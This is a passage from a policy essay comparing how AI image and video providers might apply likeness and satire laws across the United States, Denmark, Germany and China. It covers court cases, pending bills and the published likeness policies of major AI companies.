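S is stricter than every law it combines unless one of those laws permits only what all the others permit, in which case S matches that law. For example, the American NO FAKES bill excuses genuine satire with or without a label, whereas French law excuses AI-made images that are labelled or obviously artificial, whether or not they are satire. Realistic satire without a label is therefore excused only under the American bill, and a labelled clip of an actor reading a bedtime story only under French law. Both excuse satire that is labelled or obviously artificial, and S would permit nothing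 beyond that.

In *Exporting Standards*, Anu Bradford (2014) noticed the same effect in the regulation of ordinary products. She wrote that companies unable to separate their markets may end up meeting a stricter standard than any single regulator required.

How much stricter the common rule is than each country's own rule depends on how much the countries' refusals overlap. Suppose that each of four countries permits 80 of every 100 requests. If they all refuse the same 20, the common rule also permits 80. If their refusals are statistically independent, it permits about 41, since 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. If no two countries refuse the same request, it permits 20.

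### Five requests in four countries

The table below applies the definition to five requests. It shows whether a user in each country could lawfully make the item and post it publicly there without the consent of the person depicted or her heirs. Only the first item has a visible label. The singer died 15 years ago, and the user shares the new song for free. The Danish column assumes the pending bill has become law, and the American column assumes a state that gives heirs no rights. The answers are illustrative readings of the laws, and no court has ruled on these exact cases.

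| Request | United States | Denmark (bill) | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled satire of a living politician | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (contested) |
| The same satire, unlabelled | Yes (contested) | Yes (contested) | No (contested) | No |
| New song in a dead singer's voice | Yes (contested) | No | Yes (contested) | No |
| Realistic picture of a private person in swimwear | Yes (contested) | No | No | No |
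| Advert with a living actor | No | No | No | No |

Seven of the 20 answers rest on contested law. China's public-interest exception could in theory cover political satire. An American court might treat a convincing, unlabelled satirical video as a false statement of fact, and a Danish court might find it seriously harmful misinformation. A German court might decide that a minister singing against her own government is too absurd to deceive anyone. The dead singer's heirs would have a better case in California, and Germany's ten-year limit is written for pictures and may not cover voices. The swimwear picture probably falls outside the American federal act on intimate images, but the person shown might still sue under a state's privacy law.

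Each request can come from any of the four countries, which makes 20 combinations. The next table shows how many of these the provider would serve under each of three policies. The last column assumes a cautious provider that refuses whenever a "yes" is contested.

| Policy | All four countries (of 20) | Without China (of 15) | All four, contested "yes" refused (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest common rule | 0 | 3 | 0 |
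| Law of each user's country | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| American home-country standard | 16 | 12 | 4 |

With all four countries included, the common rule is Chinese law, which permits none of the examples. Without China, the common rule permits only the labelled satire. Danish law by itself would permit both versions of the satire, and German law by itself would permit the labelled satire and the dead singer's song. Only the labelled satire is legal in both countries, so the combined rule is stricter than either country's law.

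A higher count is not always better. Half of the 16 combinations under the American standard would be unlawful where the user posts the result, and four of the 16 involve the swimwear picture, which the strictest rule would block for everyone. The last column shows how much of the freedom under the other two policies depends on unsettled law. The counts give each combination equal weight, although users may ask for satire far more or far less often than for a dead singer's voice.

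The advert is unlawful in every country, so refusing it worldwide blocks nothing lawful. A single strict rule is therefore easier to defend for adverts than for satire.

### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes apply one region's strict rule worldwide although no law obliges them to. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, named this pattern after the seat of the EU's institutions. The EU regulates its own market, and multinational companies then extend its standard to their other customers because a single standard suits them better. Bradford gives five conditions for this to happen:

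- The market is so large that companies cannot afford to leave it.
- Its regulators have the expertise and the powers to enforce their rules, including by shutting companies out.
- Its lawmakers prefer strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and not to something mobile, such as capital.
- Companies cannot divide their product or conduct by market, or would lose money by doing so.

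Denmark, with about six million people, is too small to meet the market-size condition alone, and a provider could withdraw from it far more easily than from the EU. The mobility condition is easier to meet, because people in Copenhagen or Munich will not move abroad to avoid a filter on a video model.

Bradford (2021) said in a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, that the condition about dividing the product explains the most in her theory. The obstacle to dividing it can be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal could not go ahead anywhere, even though American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle can also be technical, as when Google had difficulty isolating its European data collection, or economic, as when Dow Chemical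 brought all its production into line with EU chemicals law. By contrast, film distributors divide DVDs by region code, and carmakers fit different technology for different emission standards. Bradford expects no Brussels effect where such adaptation is cheap.

The theory predicts what companies will do, and Bradford says she is not arguing that strict standards are desirable. Even if every provider adopted the strictest likeness rule to save money, that would not by itself justify refusing the American's request for satire.

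### Whether a model can vary by country

Siegmann and Anderljung apply the same condition to AI by asking how early in development a company would have to split its product in two. An early split, which they call early forking, involves different training data or a separately trained model, so the company pays many of its largest costs twice. They put the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about $4.6 million, and later models have cost far more. A late split changes only what is added to the finished system. Tesla, for example, used a software update to reduce its Autopilot functions in Europe after the rules there changed, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

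If a law required that a model never learn the minister's face, the provider would have to remove her pictures from the training data. It would then have to either train a second model for other countries or give everyone the one that cannot depict her. The likeness laws of Denmark, Germany and the United States do not require this. They mainly regulate what people make, share or sell, and the provider can enforce much of that by filtering requests and outputs. Adapting a hosted model to each country's rules is therefore closer in cost to selling different versions of a DVD in different countries than to completing a merger in some countries but not others.

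Companies already vary their services by location for other reasons. According to documentation that Ansari consulted in May 2026, OpenAI offered access only in listed countries, and Anthropic let customers choose between processing in the United States and anywhere. Neither control limits what a model may depict, but Siegmann and Anderljung expect companies that already vary a product by market to keep doing so. In the 2021 interview, Bradford also said that geo-blocking could weaken the Brussels effect.

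The answer changes when a provider publicly releases its model's weights. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a restriction trained into the weights goes with every copy, whereas a filter on the provider's servers affects only that service. They gave ten language models political requests that differed only in the place concerned. Models developed in China refused much more often when the request was about China than when it was about a foreign or fictional place, even when their weights were downloadable. The experiments could not separate the effect of the weights from that of other safeguards, or show that regulation caused the refusals. Still, the results suggest that one country's political limits can reach users abroad through the model itself.

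A provider that publishes weights cannot ensure that a filter meant for Denmark stays on the copies used there. It has to train the restriction into every copy or leave it out of all of them. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a model is trivial to move between countries but its legality changes at the border, and that openly available weights make this problem worse. For a downloadable model, a single worldwide rule may be the only one the provider can build in, although users with enough skill can remove it.

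Competition weakens the case for a strict worldwide rule. Siegmann and Anderljung note that outside the EU, products that comply with EU law compete with products that do not. If one provider refuses to depict the singing minister anywhere in the world, the American can try a rival or run a downloaded model. A strict rule therefore protects the minister only if most providers adopt it. This is possible in a market with few large companies, as when Google and Facebook applied the EU's code of conduct on hate speech worldwide.

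### Access to the EU market as a lever

Legislators could take the choice away from companies by making access to their market depend on what companies do elsewhere. The European Parliament proposed a rule of this kind in *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, a resolution it adopted in March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. According to Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, the resolution calls for EU law to govern the use of European works in training even when the training happens abroad. Models that don't comply would be "barred from being placed or made available on the EU market".

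The resolution is not binding. The European Commission welcomed it in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), but Kochetkov found that the Commission had started no legislative procedure to carry out the proposal. He also considers it an open question whether such a condition is compatible with World Trade Organization rules.

Extending the proposal from copyright to likeness would be a larger step. For copyright, the EU can argue that it is regulating a product on its own market, because training produces one set of weights that the provider then offers in Europe. A likeness rule would have to let a provider serve Danes only if it also refused certain clips to Americans. That would make the product legally indivisible, like the Honeywell merger, even though a cheap filter could divide it by country.

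Bradford reports that the EU answers charges of regulatory imperialism by saying it only asks foreign companies to follow its rules when they operate in its market. That defence would not cover a condition on how a provider treats Americans in the United States. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from an American technology think tank, endorses the criticism that market-access conditions extend rules to people who had no democratic say in them. Such a condition would put the American satirist in that position, though American law already does the same to the Danish minister.

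### When the strictest law protects a ruler

The definition of S counts every law, whatever its purpose. Section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code punishes defaming, insulting or threatening the king, queen, heir or regent with three to fifteen years in prison. A provider that served Thailand and applied the strictest rule everywhere would have to refuse a Danish cartoonist's request for a video mocking the Thai king. Liu and colleagues note that China requires generative AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, and the common rule, taken literally, would apply that standard to a comedian in Ohio.

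Under this rule, any government whose market the provider wants to keep can also restrict what people everywhere may make by passing a law at home, but no government can loosen the restrictions alone. If Danish voters demanded a broader exemption for satire, the common rule would not change until every stricter country had adopted one too. Bradford describes a similar imbalance in trade, where a country that dislikes the EU's strict standards gains nothing by competing with them, because only an even stricter standard would prevail.

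A provider can avoid a country's law by leaving that country, since S includes only the countries it serves. But local users then lose the service, and a government with a large market can make leaving very expensive.

### Counting only acceptable laws

The usual reply is that the provider should count only laws that meet human rights standards. One test is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, which allows a restriction on expression only if it has a basis in law, serves a listed aim such as protecting other people's rights or reputations, and is necessary for that aim. The committee that monitors the treaty stated in 2011 that an insult to a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty, and it expressed concern about laws against insulting monarchs. The provider would therefore disregard Section 112.

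The test is harder to apply to the likeness provisions of China's Civil Code, which serve an aim that the treaty recognises but lack an express exception for satire. If the provider disregarded them, private people would lose a protection that few would call abusive. The provider could instead keep them and add an exception for satire, but it would then be applying a rule that no legislature had passed.

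Democratic countries' laws raise the same difficulty. A restriction that people cannot understand in advance may fail the requirement of a basis in law, so the think tank Justitia's complaint about the vague term "misinformation" in the Danish bill has some weight. An American lawyer might reject the bill for that vagueness, while a European judge might accept it. Because human rights treaties leave states room to differ, several incompatible laws can pass the test, and the provider would still apply the strictest of them to everyone.

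In the 2021 interview, Bradford said that some Silicon Valley companies already make this kind of selection. They follow the EU's rules on speech, which are stricter than American ones, but not China's, which are stricter still. She attributed this to the values behind the rules and to the companies' wish to keep their customers' trust. If she is right, companies use a judgment about values to choose which laws count before they work out which is strictest. A provider that does this cannot claim that it is only combining the world's laws, but it can still be even-handed in a narrower sense if it publishes its test, applies it to Danish and Thai law alike and lets outsiders check the results.

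Excluding a law from the worldwide rule also does not stop it from applying in its own country. In Thailand, the provider must still obey Section 112, defy it or leave. If the provider disregards China's position on satire when it writes the worldwide rule, it can offer the labelled clip in the United States, Denmark and Germany, but it must still refuse the clip to users in China. To do that, it needs a location check and a table of local exceptions, which a single rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

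## The case for the home country's speech standard

A provider that keeps its home country's speech standard applies that country's law to every user by default, and restricts more only under a binding order from another country. An American provider would make the singing-minister clip for users in Ohio, Copenhagen and Shanghai. If a Danish court then ordered it to stop showing the clip in Denmark, it would comply without changing anything elsewhere.

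American supporters distrust governments that decide how citizens may mock them. They regard realistic parody of politicians as ordinary political speech made with a new tool. The realism is part of the joke, because lyrics against the government are funnier in a minister's own voice. They also believe foreign law should not determine what Americans may make. If a company restricts speech before anyone orders it to, the foreign government does not have to defend its rule in court.

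*What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act*, published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that such pressure is already working. It cites a February 2026 House Judiciary Committee report that counted more than 100 closed-door meetings since 2020 in which the European Commission pressed social media companies to adopt worldwide moderation rules. It also cites the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025. The fine is weaker evidence because it concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not users' posts.

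### First Amendment limits on publicity claims

The Falwell ruling protects parody against claims for emotional distress. A claim that someone exploited a person's identity raises a separate question, which the Supreme Court has considered only once, in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977). A television station had broadcast a human cannonball's entire 15-second act, and the court held that the First Amendment did not shield the station from his claim. The court set no general test, so lower courts devised several.

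California's courts ask whether a work is transformative. In 2001 the state's Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, because their likeness was the substance of the work and he had added nothing significant to it. Two years later the court protected a comic book whose half-worm villains were based on the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter. Realism counts against the defendant under this test. In 2013 two federal appeals courts rejected a transformative-use defence for video games that copied college football players and showed them playing football.

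Other courts use tests that care less about realism:

- A federal appeals court in New York ruled in 1989, in Ginger Rogers's case over the title of a Fellini film, that an artist may use a celebrity's name unless it is wholly unrelated to the work or the work is a disguised advertisement.
- Missouri's Supreme Court asked in 2003 whether the predominant purpose was commercial or expressive, and ruled for a hockey player whose name a comic book had given to a villain.
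- The federal appeals court for the western states applied strict scrutiny in 2016 to a soldier's claim that *The Hurt Locker* was based on him. Strict scrutiny requires a restriction to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and his claim failed.

The minister would probably lose under all three of these. The result under California's test is less certain. The clip copies her face and voice exactly, but the song and the situation are the user's own. In 2011, a California appeals court ruled for the band No Doubt in a case about a game that used exact likenesses of its members. The figures could perform songs the band would never have chosen, but the court ruled for the band because they were still doing what it was famous for. The minister is not known for singing, which helps the user.

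All these defendants had used the likeness in their own work. A provider sells access to a model that can depict almost anyone, and the minister could argue that the provider profits from her face even if the user does not. The courts have not settled how the tests apply to that argument.

### Kohls v. Bonta

American courts have tested realistic political parody most directly in a dispute over California's election laws. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". According to his lawyers' case page, *Kohls v. Bonta* (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2024), he sued on 17 September, minutes after Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills against such videos.

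AB 2839 prohibited election-related media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record, if it was likely to harm a candidate. Any recipient could sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer of a prescribed size. AB 2655 required large platforms to act against deceptive election content.

On 29 August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal district court in California struck down AB 2839. Judge John Mendez found that the law singled out speech by topic and viewpoint, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones. It also treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than satirists, so he applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, and mentioned the 2024 robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. But he found that the state could have used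 narrower means, such as limiting the law to false statements about when and where to vote, or letting only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue. He also rejected the required disclaimer because it would "kill the joke" and fill the screen in many of the videos.

This reasoning helps the American user much more against a state that wants to suppress the clip for the public's benefit than against the minister herself. Mendez named defamation, privacy torts and copyright among the existing remedies that made AB 2839 unnecessary, and he objected that the statute let people sue without having suffered an injury. A claim by the person depicted is the kind of remedy he preferred.

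Mendez also entered judgment against AB 2655. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he found that it violated Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post. California appealed on 19 September 2025. The plaintiffs defended the judgment on AB 2655 in their brief of 11 March 2026. No report of an appeal ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

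In September 2026, a second federal judge reached a similar result, blocking Montana's ban on undisclosed AI in political advertisements on First Amendment grounds (Charles, 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*). A political action committee accused of breaking the law had brought the case (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). Kohls and a state legislator also sued in Minnesota, where a judge refused a preliminary injunction in January 2025 without deciding whether the statute was constitutional. These are trial-court rulings on election laws, so they don't settle how courts would treat a general likeness law.

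### Foreign judgments and the SPEECH Act

American law also limits the enforcement of foreign defamation judgments in the United States. Congress unanimously passed the SPEECH Act in 2010, after a Saudi businessman had sued an American author in London over a book that sold 23 copies in England. Under the Act, an American court may enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech in that case at least as well as American law does, or if the defendant would have lost under American law anyway. The party seeking enforcement must prove that one of these conditions is met.

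The act covers likeness claims only as far as they fit its definition of defamation. Besides libel and slander, the definition includes any "similar claim" alleging that speech is false, has damaged a reputation or caused emotional distress, has presented someone in a false light, or has led to criticism, dishonour or condemnation. A German judgment over hidden manipulation of a face would probably be covered, because the complaint is that the picture misstates how somebody looks. A Danish judgment for the minister would probably be covered too, if she argued that viewers believed she had really sung the song. A Chinese judgment based only on lack of consent fits the definition poorly, as does a claim by a dead singer's heirs that someone used his voice without a licence, which resembles a property claim.

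A foreign judgment outside the SPEECH Act is not automatically enforceable. Most U.S. states let their courts refuse foreign judgments that offend public policy, and their recognition statutes generally cover only awards of money, excluding fines and penalties. The SPEECH Act covers final court judgments, so it does not cover a regulator's fine.

The act also protects online services by requiring that a foreign defamation judgment against them be consistent with Section 230. A platform that hosts the clip can rely on this protection more safely than the provider whose model generated it, because Section 230 covers information supplied by someone else, and the model arguably creates the clip itself.

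### The FTC letters and the GRANITE bills

On 21 August 2025, Andrew Ferguson of the FTC sent letters to 14 companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and X. Each of these five had a generative model or a sister company with one. Ferguson relied on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. He argued that Americans do not expect a company to censor them to appease a foreign power, so such censorship could deceive them, especially if the company hides the reason. He also suggested that applying a foreign country's rules to consumers outside that country might be unfair.

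A provider can largely answer the deception theory by publishing its rule and the reason for it. The unfairness theory would be harder to answer, but the FTC would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. Users who can take the same request to a rival model can easily avoid that injury. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called the use of Section 5 against online censorship a novel legal theory. If the FTC sued a provider for refusing to depict the minister, the provider would have a First Amendment defence of its own, because the government would be penalising its choice of what to produce.

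State legislators tried a stronger measure in 2026. What supporters call the "shield" in Wyoming's GRANITE bill would have barred the state's courts and agencies from enforcing foreign censorship orders. The "sword" would have let residents sue foreign governments for at least $1 million per violation, or 10% of the defendant's US-related revenue if that was greater. According to the official record of the *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026), the House passed the bill 46 to 12 on 23 February, and the Senate did not take it up on 3 March. R Street pointed out that a federal statute gives foreign governments immunity from such suits, and that a state cannot remove it. *The Diet GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026) described a narrower version, without the right to sue, that supporters gave to legislators in New Hampshire. West Virginia senators introduced their own version, *Senate Bill 923* (2026), in February.

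The federal GRANITE bill, H.R. 10174, is mainly defensive. According to R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026), it would stop every American court from enforcing foreign judgments, fines, orders or demands based on a foreign censorship law. It would therefore cover the regulators' fines that the SPEECH Act omits. A person subject to a foreign censorship judgment could get a declaration that it is unenforceable in the United States, but no damages. The bill's definition of a censorship law includes compelled disclosures that would chill speech and conflict with the First Amendment, so it might cover a Chinese or Indian labelling order against a satirist. The bill was still pending on 18 November 2026, when Inserra (2026) endorsed it in *The GRANITE Act* for the libertarian Cato Institute.

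The table applies the test from *Hartford Fire*, under which two laws truly conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it forbid a provider to obey a Danish order? |
|---|---|---|
| SPEECH Act | In force | No; it binds American courts |
| FTC letters | Warning only | Not for viewers in Denmark; possibly for American users |
| Federal GRANITE bill | Pending | No; it would bind American courts |
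| Wyoming GRANITE bill | Not passed | No; it would bind state bodies and expose foreign governments to suits |

None of these creates a true conflict over an order limited to Denmark. A conflict could arise if a Danish court ordered removal worldwide and the FTC's untested theory succeeded, because the provider would then have to choose which to obey. Until then, the letters are political pressure supported by a legal argument. They can still change a company's behaviour, since it may prefer to avoid an FTC investigation even if it expects to win.

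These measures also protect less than the home-country standard would. Ferguson objected to foreign rules being applied to Americans; he did not ask any company to offer Danes or Indians American freedoms. A provider that follows the law of each user's country would fully meet his objection. An American who wants the clip gets it under either policy, so the case for also giving it to a user in Copenhagen must rest on a belief in free speech for everyone rather than on American sovereignty.

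### The dispute over the NO FAKES Act

The home standard can become stricter. If Congress passed the NO FAKES bill, a provider following American law would have to adopt the bill's rules on replicas. Critics who defend American speech law abroad are trying to stop the bill.

Complete Music Update's *Music industry happy as NO FAKES Act progresses further in US Congress* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz asked in committee whether the bill does enough to protect the use of AI for parody. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the bill will make it easier to suppress satire, commentary and other lawful speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, objects that the First Amendment has no general exception for digital replicas, and that existing law on fraud and defamation already covers many harmful replicas.

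One criticism is that liability gives platforms a financial reason to remove clips that may be lawful. Suppose a platform earns one dollar from hosting a satirical clip, and faces damages of $25,000 if it ignores a notice and a court later finds the clip unlawful. On those figures alone, removing the clip makes financial sense whenever the chance of losing exceeds one in 25,000. The trade group NetChoice made this objection in Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) and called the bill's procedure for contesting removals unworkable.

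The sponsors answer that the bill already contains the protections its critics want. It exempts parody, news and documentaries, and Senator Chris Coons called it a "real compromise" after long talks with those affected. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, adds that the May version introduced a counter-notice that lets users dispute a removal. OpenAI and YouTube support the bill, so some American companies accept a stricter home standard than the present one.

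The counter-notice helps someone whose clip a platform has wrongly removed, but only after the removal, and satire about this week's vote may be worthless by the time the clip is restored. It doesn't help a user whose request the model refused, because there is no posted clip to restore. The exemptions matter more to the provider, and the critics' case on them depends on how courts would read "bona fide". A broad reading would protect the singing minister's impersonator, but he might have to pay a lawyer to find out whether courts would adopt it.

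EFF also objects on behalf of the people depicted. It fears that a background actor who signs a release, or a person who clicks through a platform's terms, could give a company control of their face for years. The bill limits such licences, and its supporters consider the limits adequate.

### A Chinese provider's home standard

The same policy has the opposite result when the provider is Chinese. If a Chinese company made the consent prompt required by China's deep synthesis rules its worldwide default, a comedian in Ohio would need a senator's permission to use the senator's face and voice in a satirical video. The company could describe its policy just as an American company would, as following the law of its home country.

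Chinese law does not require the company to apply the consent duty abroad, because the deep synthesis rules govern services provided within China. The company would be choosing to do so, as an American provider chooses to apply First Amendment standards to users in Copenhagen. For a private person, the Chinese rule may even be the better one. It would apply before anyone made a clip of a schoolteacher in Aarhus, although prompting the user to get her consent protects her little if the user simply claims to have it.

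Ferguson's theory would count against the Chinese company, since the company would be applying a foreign government's rules to Americans. An American who agrees with him cannot then defend the home-country standard as a neutral principle for all providers. He can consistently argue that the freer rule should prevail wherever the provider is based, and that an American clip forces nobody in Denmark to watch it, but this argument rests on the value of free speech. He must also answer the minister, who objects to the clip's use of her face, whether or not she watches it.

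The United States has no single standard to apply abroad. State laws differ on what a dead singer's heirs can control, so an American provider must choose which state's law to follow. NetChoice complains that even the NO FAKES Act would not create the uniform national rule its sponsors promised.

### Waiting for an order

Under the home-country standard, a person abroad who wants more protection than American law gives must find the clip, identify who made or hosts it, and persuade a court to act. Suppose a clip receives half of its remaining views each day. Removal by the platform after 48 hours would prevent a quarter of the total views, while a court order after 30 days would prevent fewer than one in a billion. Real clips spread less regularly, and some become popular again months later, but a court is usually too slow to stop the initial spread.

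California made a similar argument in *Kohls*. Its expert testified that political deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert replied that crowdsourced notes and AI fact-checking were already working at scale, and the court found that California had not shown these alternatives to be inadequate. A correction can repair a false belief about what a candidate said, but it does little for a woman in a fabricated intimate picture, which humiliates her even when everyone knows it is fake. The regulators who investigated Grok in January 2026 acted only after its sexualised images had circulated.

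Defenders of waiting for a court have a good argument that it guards against mistakes. A court hears both the speaker and the person depicted, and it gives reasons that others can challenge. A filter that refuses the request in advance does neither. For a minister with a press office and lawyers, the delay may be acceptable because it keeps political satire available. A private person has less chance of answering in public and less money to sue.

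A further inequality is that the schoolteacher's protection would depend on where the company that made the fake has staff and assets. Alexandersson (2026) points out in *GRANITE ACT* that most large social media companies have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, which the American bill would hardly protect. A Danish order can therefore be binding in practice on a provider with staff and assets in the EU, but it has almost no force against a small American firm without them.

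Many duties also bind a company before any court or regulator contacts it. The EU bans AI tools for making non-consensual intimate images, so a provider that offers one there breaks the law from the first day. American law has moved in the same direction with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which lets victims demand removal of these images without going to court. A provider could refuse in advance to make intimate fakes and still apply the American standard to political satire. That would leave the schoolteacher without early protection against a realistic, non-sexual fake of her insulting her pupils, which her employer may see before any judge does.

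## The case for one consent rule set by the company

Under a consent rule, the provider requires an identifiable person's agreement to any realistic depiction of them, wherever the user is. The schoolteacher in Aarhus gets the same protection from a stranger in Ohio as from a colleague in the next classroom. The rule is stricter than American law, which lets a user mock the minister without asking her. If it covers only living people, it is looser than the Danish bill, which would protect the dead for 50 years.

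Supporters point out that most likeness laws depend on whether the person agreed. This is true of Germany's picture statute, China's Civil Code, the American rights of publicity and both pending bills. They differ mainly in the exceptions they allow when consent is missing, such as satire or the passage of time. Consent therefore removes much of the conflict. If an actor licenses her face for an advertisement, the likeness objection disappears in nearly every country, and the provider doesn't need to guess where the customer is.

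The rule is also simple. The model may not realistically imitate a living person without that person's agreement. Users don't need to know any law to predict whether a request will be allowed, and the person depicted can tell at once whether the provider has broken its promise.

These advantages shrink when nobody has consented, as in all five requests compared earlier, which ranged from labelled satire to an advert with a living actor. A rule requiring consent only from living people would refuse four of the requests in every country and allow only the new song in the dead singer's voice. It would therefore allow four of the 20 combinations of request and country, but only two of those, the song in the United States and in Germany, are lawful. Following the law of each user's country would allow eight combinations, all lawful.

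A single consent rule cannot replace every local rule. China and India require labels on AI-made media even if the person shown agreed, and some countries ban pornography even if every participant consented. The provider still needs some country-specific settings, though fewer than if it based its likeness rules on each country's law.

### What five companies have published

No large provider applies the one-sentence rule without qualification. OpenAI's usage policies of 29 October 2025 forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This condition resembles the Danish bill's test of confusion and allows an obvious cartoon of the minister. Google's prohibited use policy of December 2024 bars impersonating an individual, "living or dead", without disclosure and in order to deceive. Google requires consent to use biometric data only where the law does,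 so that requirement still varies by country.

Meta is more permissive about famous people. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters in August 2025 that "we permit the generation of images containing public figures", but that Meta's policies aimed to prohibit nude or sexually suggestive images. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" in its January 2025 acceptable use policy. The policy also barred violations of privacy and the right of publicity, so much of xAI's rule depends on what local law protects.

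The Chinese company ByteDance came closest to a rule based purely on consent. In February 2026, after a reviewer showed that its video model Seedance 2.0 could reproduce his voice from a photograph of his face, ByteDance suspended that function. Its Jimeng app stopped accepting pictures of real people as references, and users had to pass a live check to create a digital double of themselves.

| Company and date of rule | Private people | Living public figures | The dead | Satire | Difference by country |
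|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Consent needed if the result could confuse | Same; opt-out for images (March 2025), opt-in for video (September 2025) | Estates could opt out of Sora | Room for what is obviously fake | One worldwide policy |
| Google, December 2024 | No deceptive impersonation; biometric consent where law requires it | Same | Same as the living | Disclosure removes the charge of impersonation | Yes, through local consent law |
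| Meta, August 2025 | No intimate images | Allowed, unless sexual | No separate rule in Stone's statement | Labelled parody characters accepted | Posts blocked by country after legal review |
| xAI, January 2025 | No pornography; local privacy law | No pornography; local publicity law | As far as local law protects them | As far as local law allows | Since January 2026, some images of real people blocked where illegal |
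| ByteDance, February 2026 | Own likeness only, after a live check | Same | Unable to pass a live check | Blocked with other uses of real photographs | Announced for the Chinese service |

The companies' written policies on sexual images largely agree, and Grok's rivals refused when Reuters reporters asked for degrading edits of people who had not consented. The companies differ most over public figures. Meta allows images of them by default, ByteDance refuses them by default, and OpenAI has tried both approaches.

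### How OpenAI changed its default

OpenAI's *Sora System Card*, published with the first version of its video generator in December 2024, listed misuse of likeness among the risks. OpenAI relaxed its rule for still pictures on 25 March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT and described the safeguards in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*, called the new policy on public figures much more permissive than the one for DALL-E, the earlier generator. He quoted OpenAI's statement that "we are not blocking the capability to generate adult public figures". Public figures who objected could opt out.

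In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang (2025), who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, granted that public figures are tricky where news, satire and the interests of the person depicted overlap. She explained that OpenAI created an opt-out list because it did not want to decide who was "important enough" to deserve protection.

An opt-out treats people equally only if they all know about it. A film star has an agent who reads policy announcements, but the schoolteacher may not learn that a model can depict her until a pupil shows her the result. She would also have to opt out separately with every other provider.

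Six months later OpenAI chose the opposite default for video. Sora 2 came out on 30 September 2025 with an app for sharing clips. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company blocked text requests for videos of public figures, and blocked videos of real people in general unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, later renamed characters. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised users that "only you decide who can use your characters". Users could withdraw access at any time, and could see and delete any video that included their likeness, even another user's unpublished draft. Fictional characters had weaker protection at first because their owners had to opt out, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*.

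The opt-in rule did not cover the dead. Users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his family found disrespectful, and in mid-October OpenAI stopped depictions of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025), OpenAI maintained that there are "strong free speech interests" in depicting dead public figures, but let estates and authorised representatives opt out by asking it not to use a likeness.

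Bryan Cranston's case was different because the opt-in rule already covered him. The actor had not opted in, yet his face and voice appeared in Sora videos. OpenAI called them "unintentional generations", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. Cranston went to his union, SAG-AFTRA. Hollywood's talent agencies had already complained, and one of them, United Talent Agency, called use without "consent, credit or compensation" exploitation (Michigan Public, 2025). On 20 October OpenAI kept the opt-in rule unchanged, but announced stronger filters for voices and faces and promised to answer complaints "expeditiously".

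*Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in the University of Miami Law Review, accuses OpenAI of releasing tools first and dealing with ethical concerns later, which leaves individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse. This criticism fits the King videos well, because OpenAI had chosen to allow them. It fits the Cranston videos less well, because OpenAI had promised to prevent them but failed to, although Cranston also had to complain before the company fixed the problem.

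The last version of the rule loosened the opt-in for private people. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026), users could animate photographs of family and friends "after attesting that they have consent" from the people shown. OpenAI filtered these videos more strictly than characters, and pictures of children even more strictly. Public figures still had to opt in.

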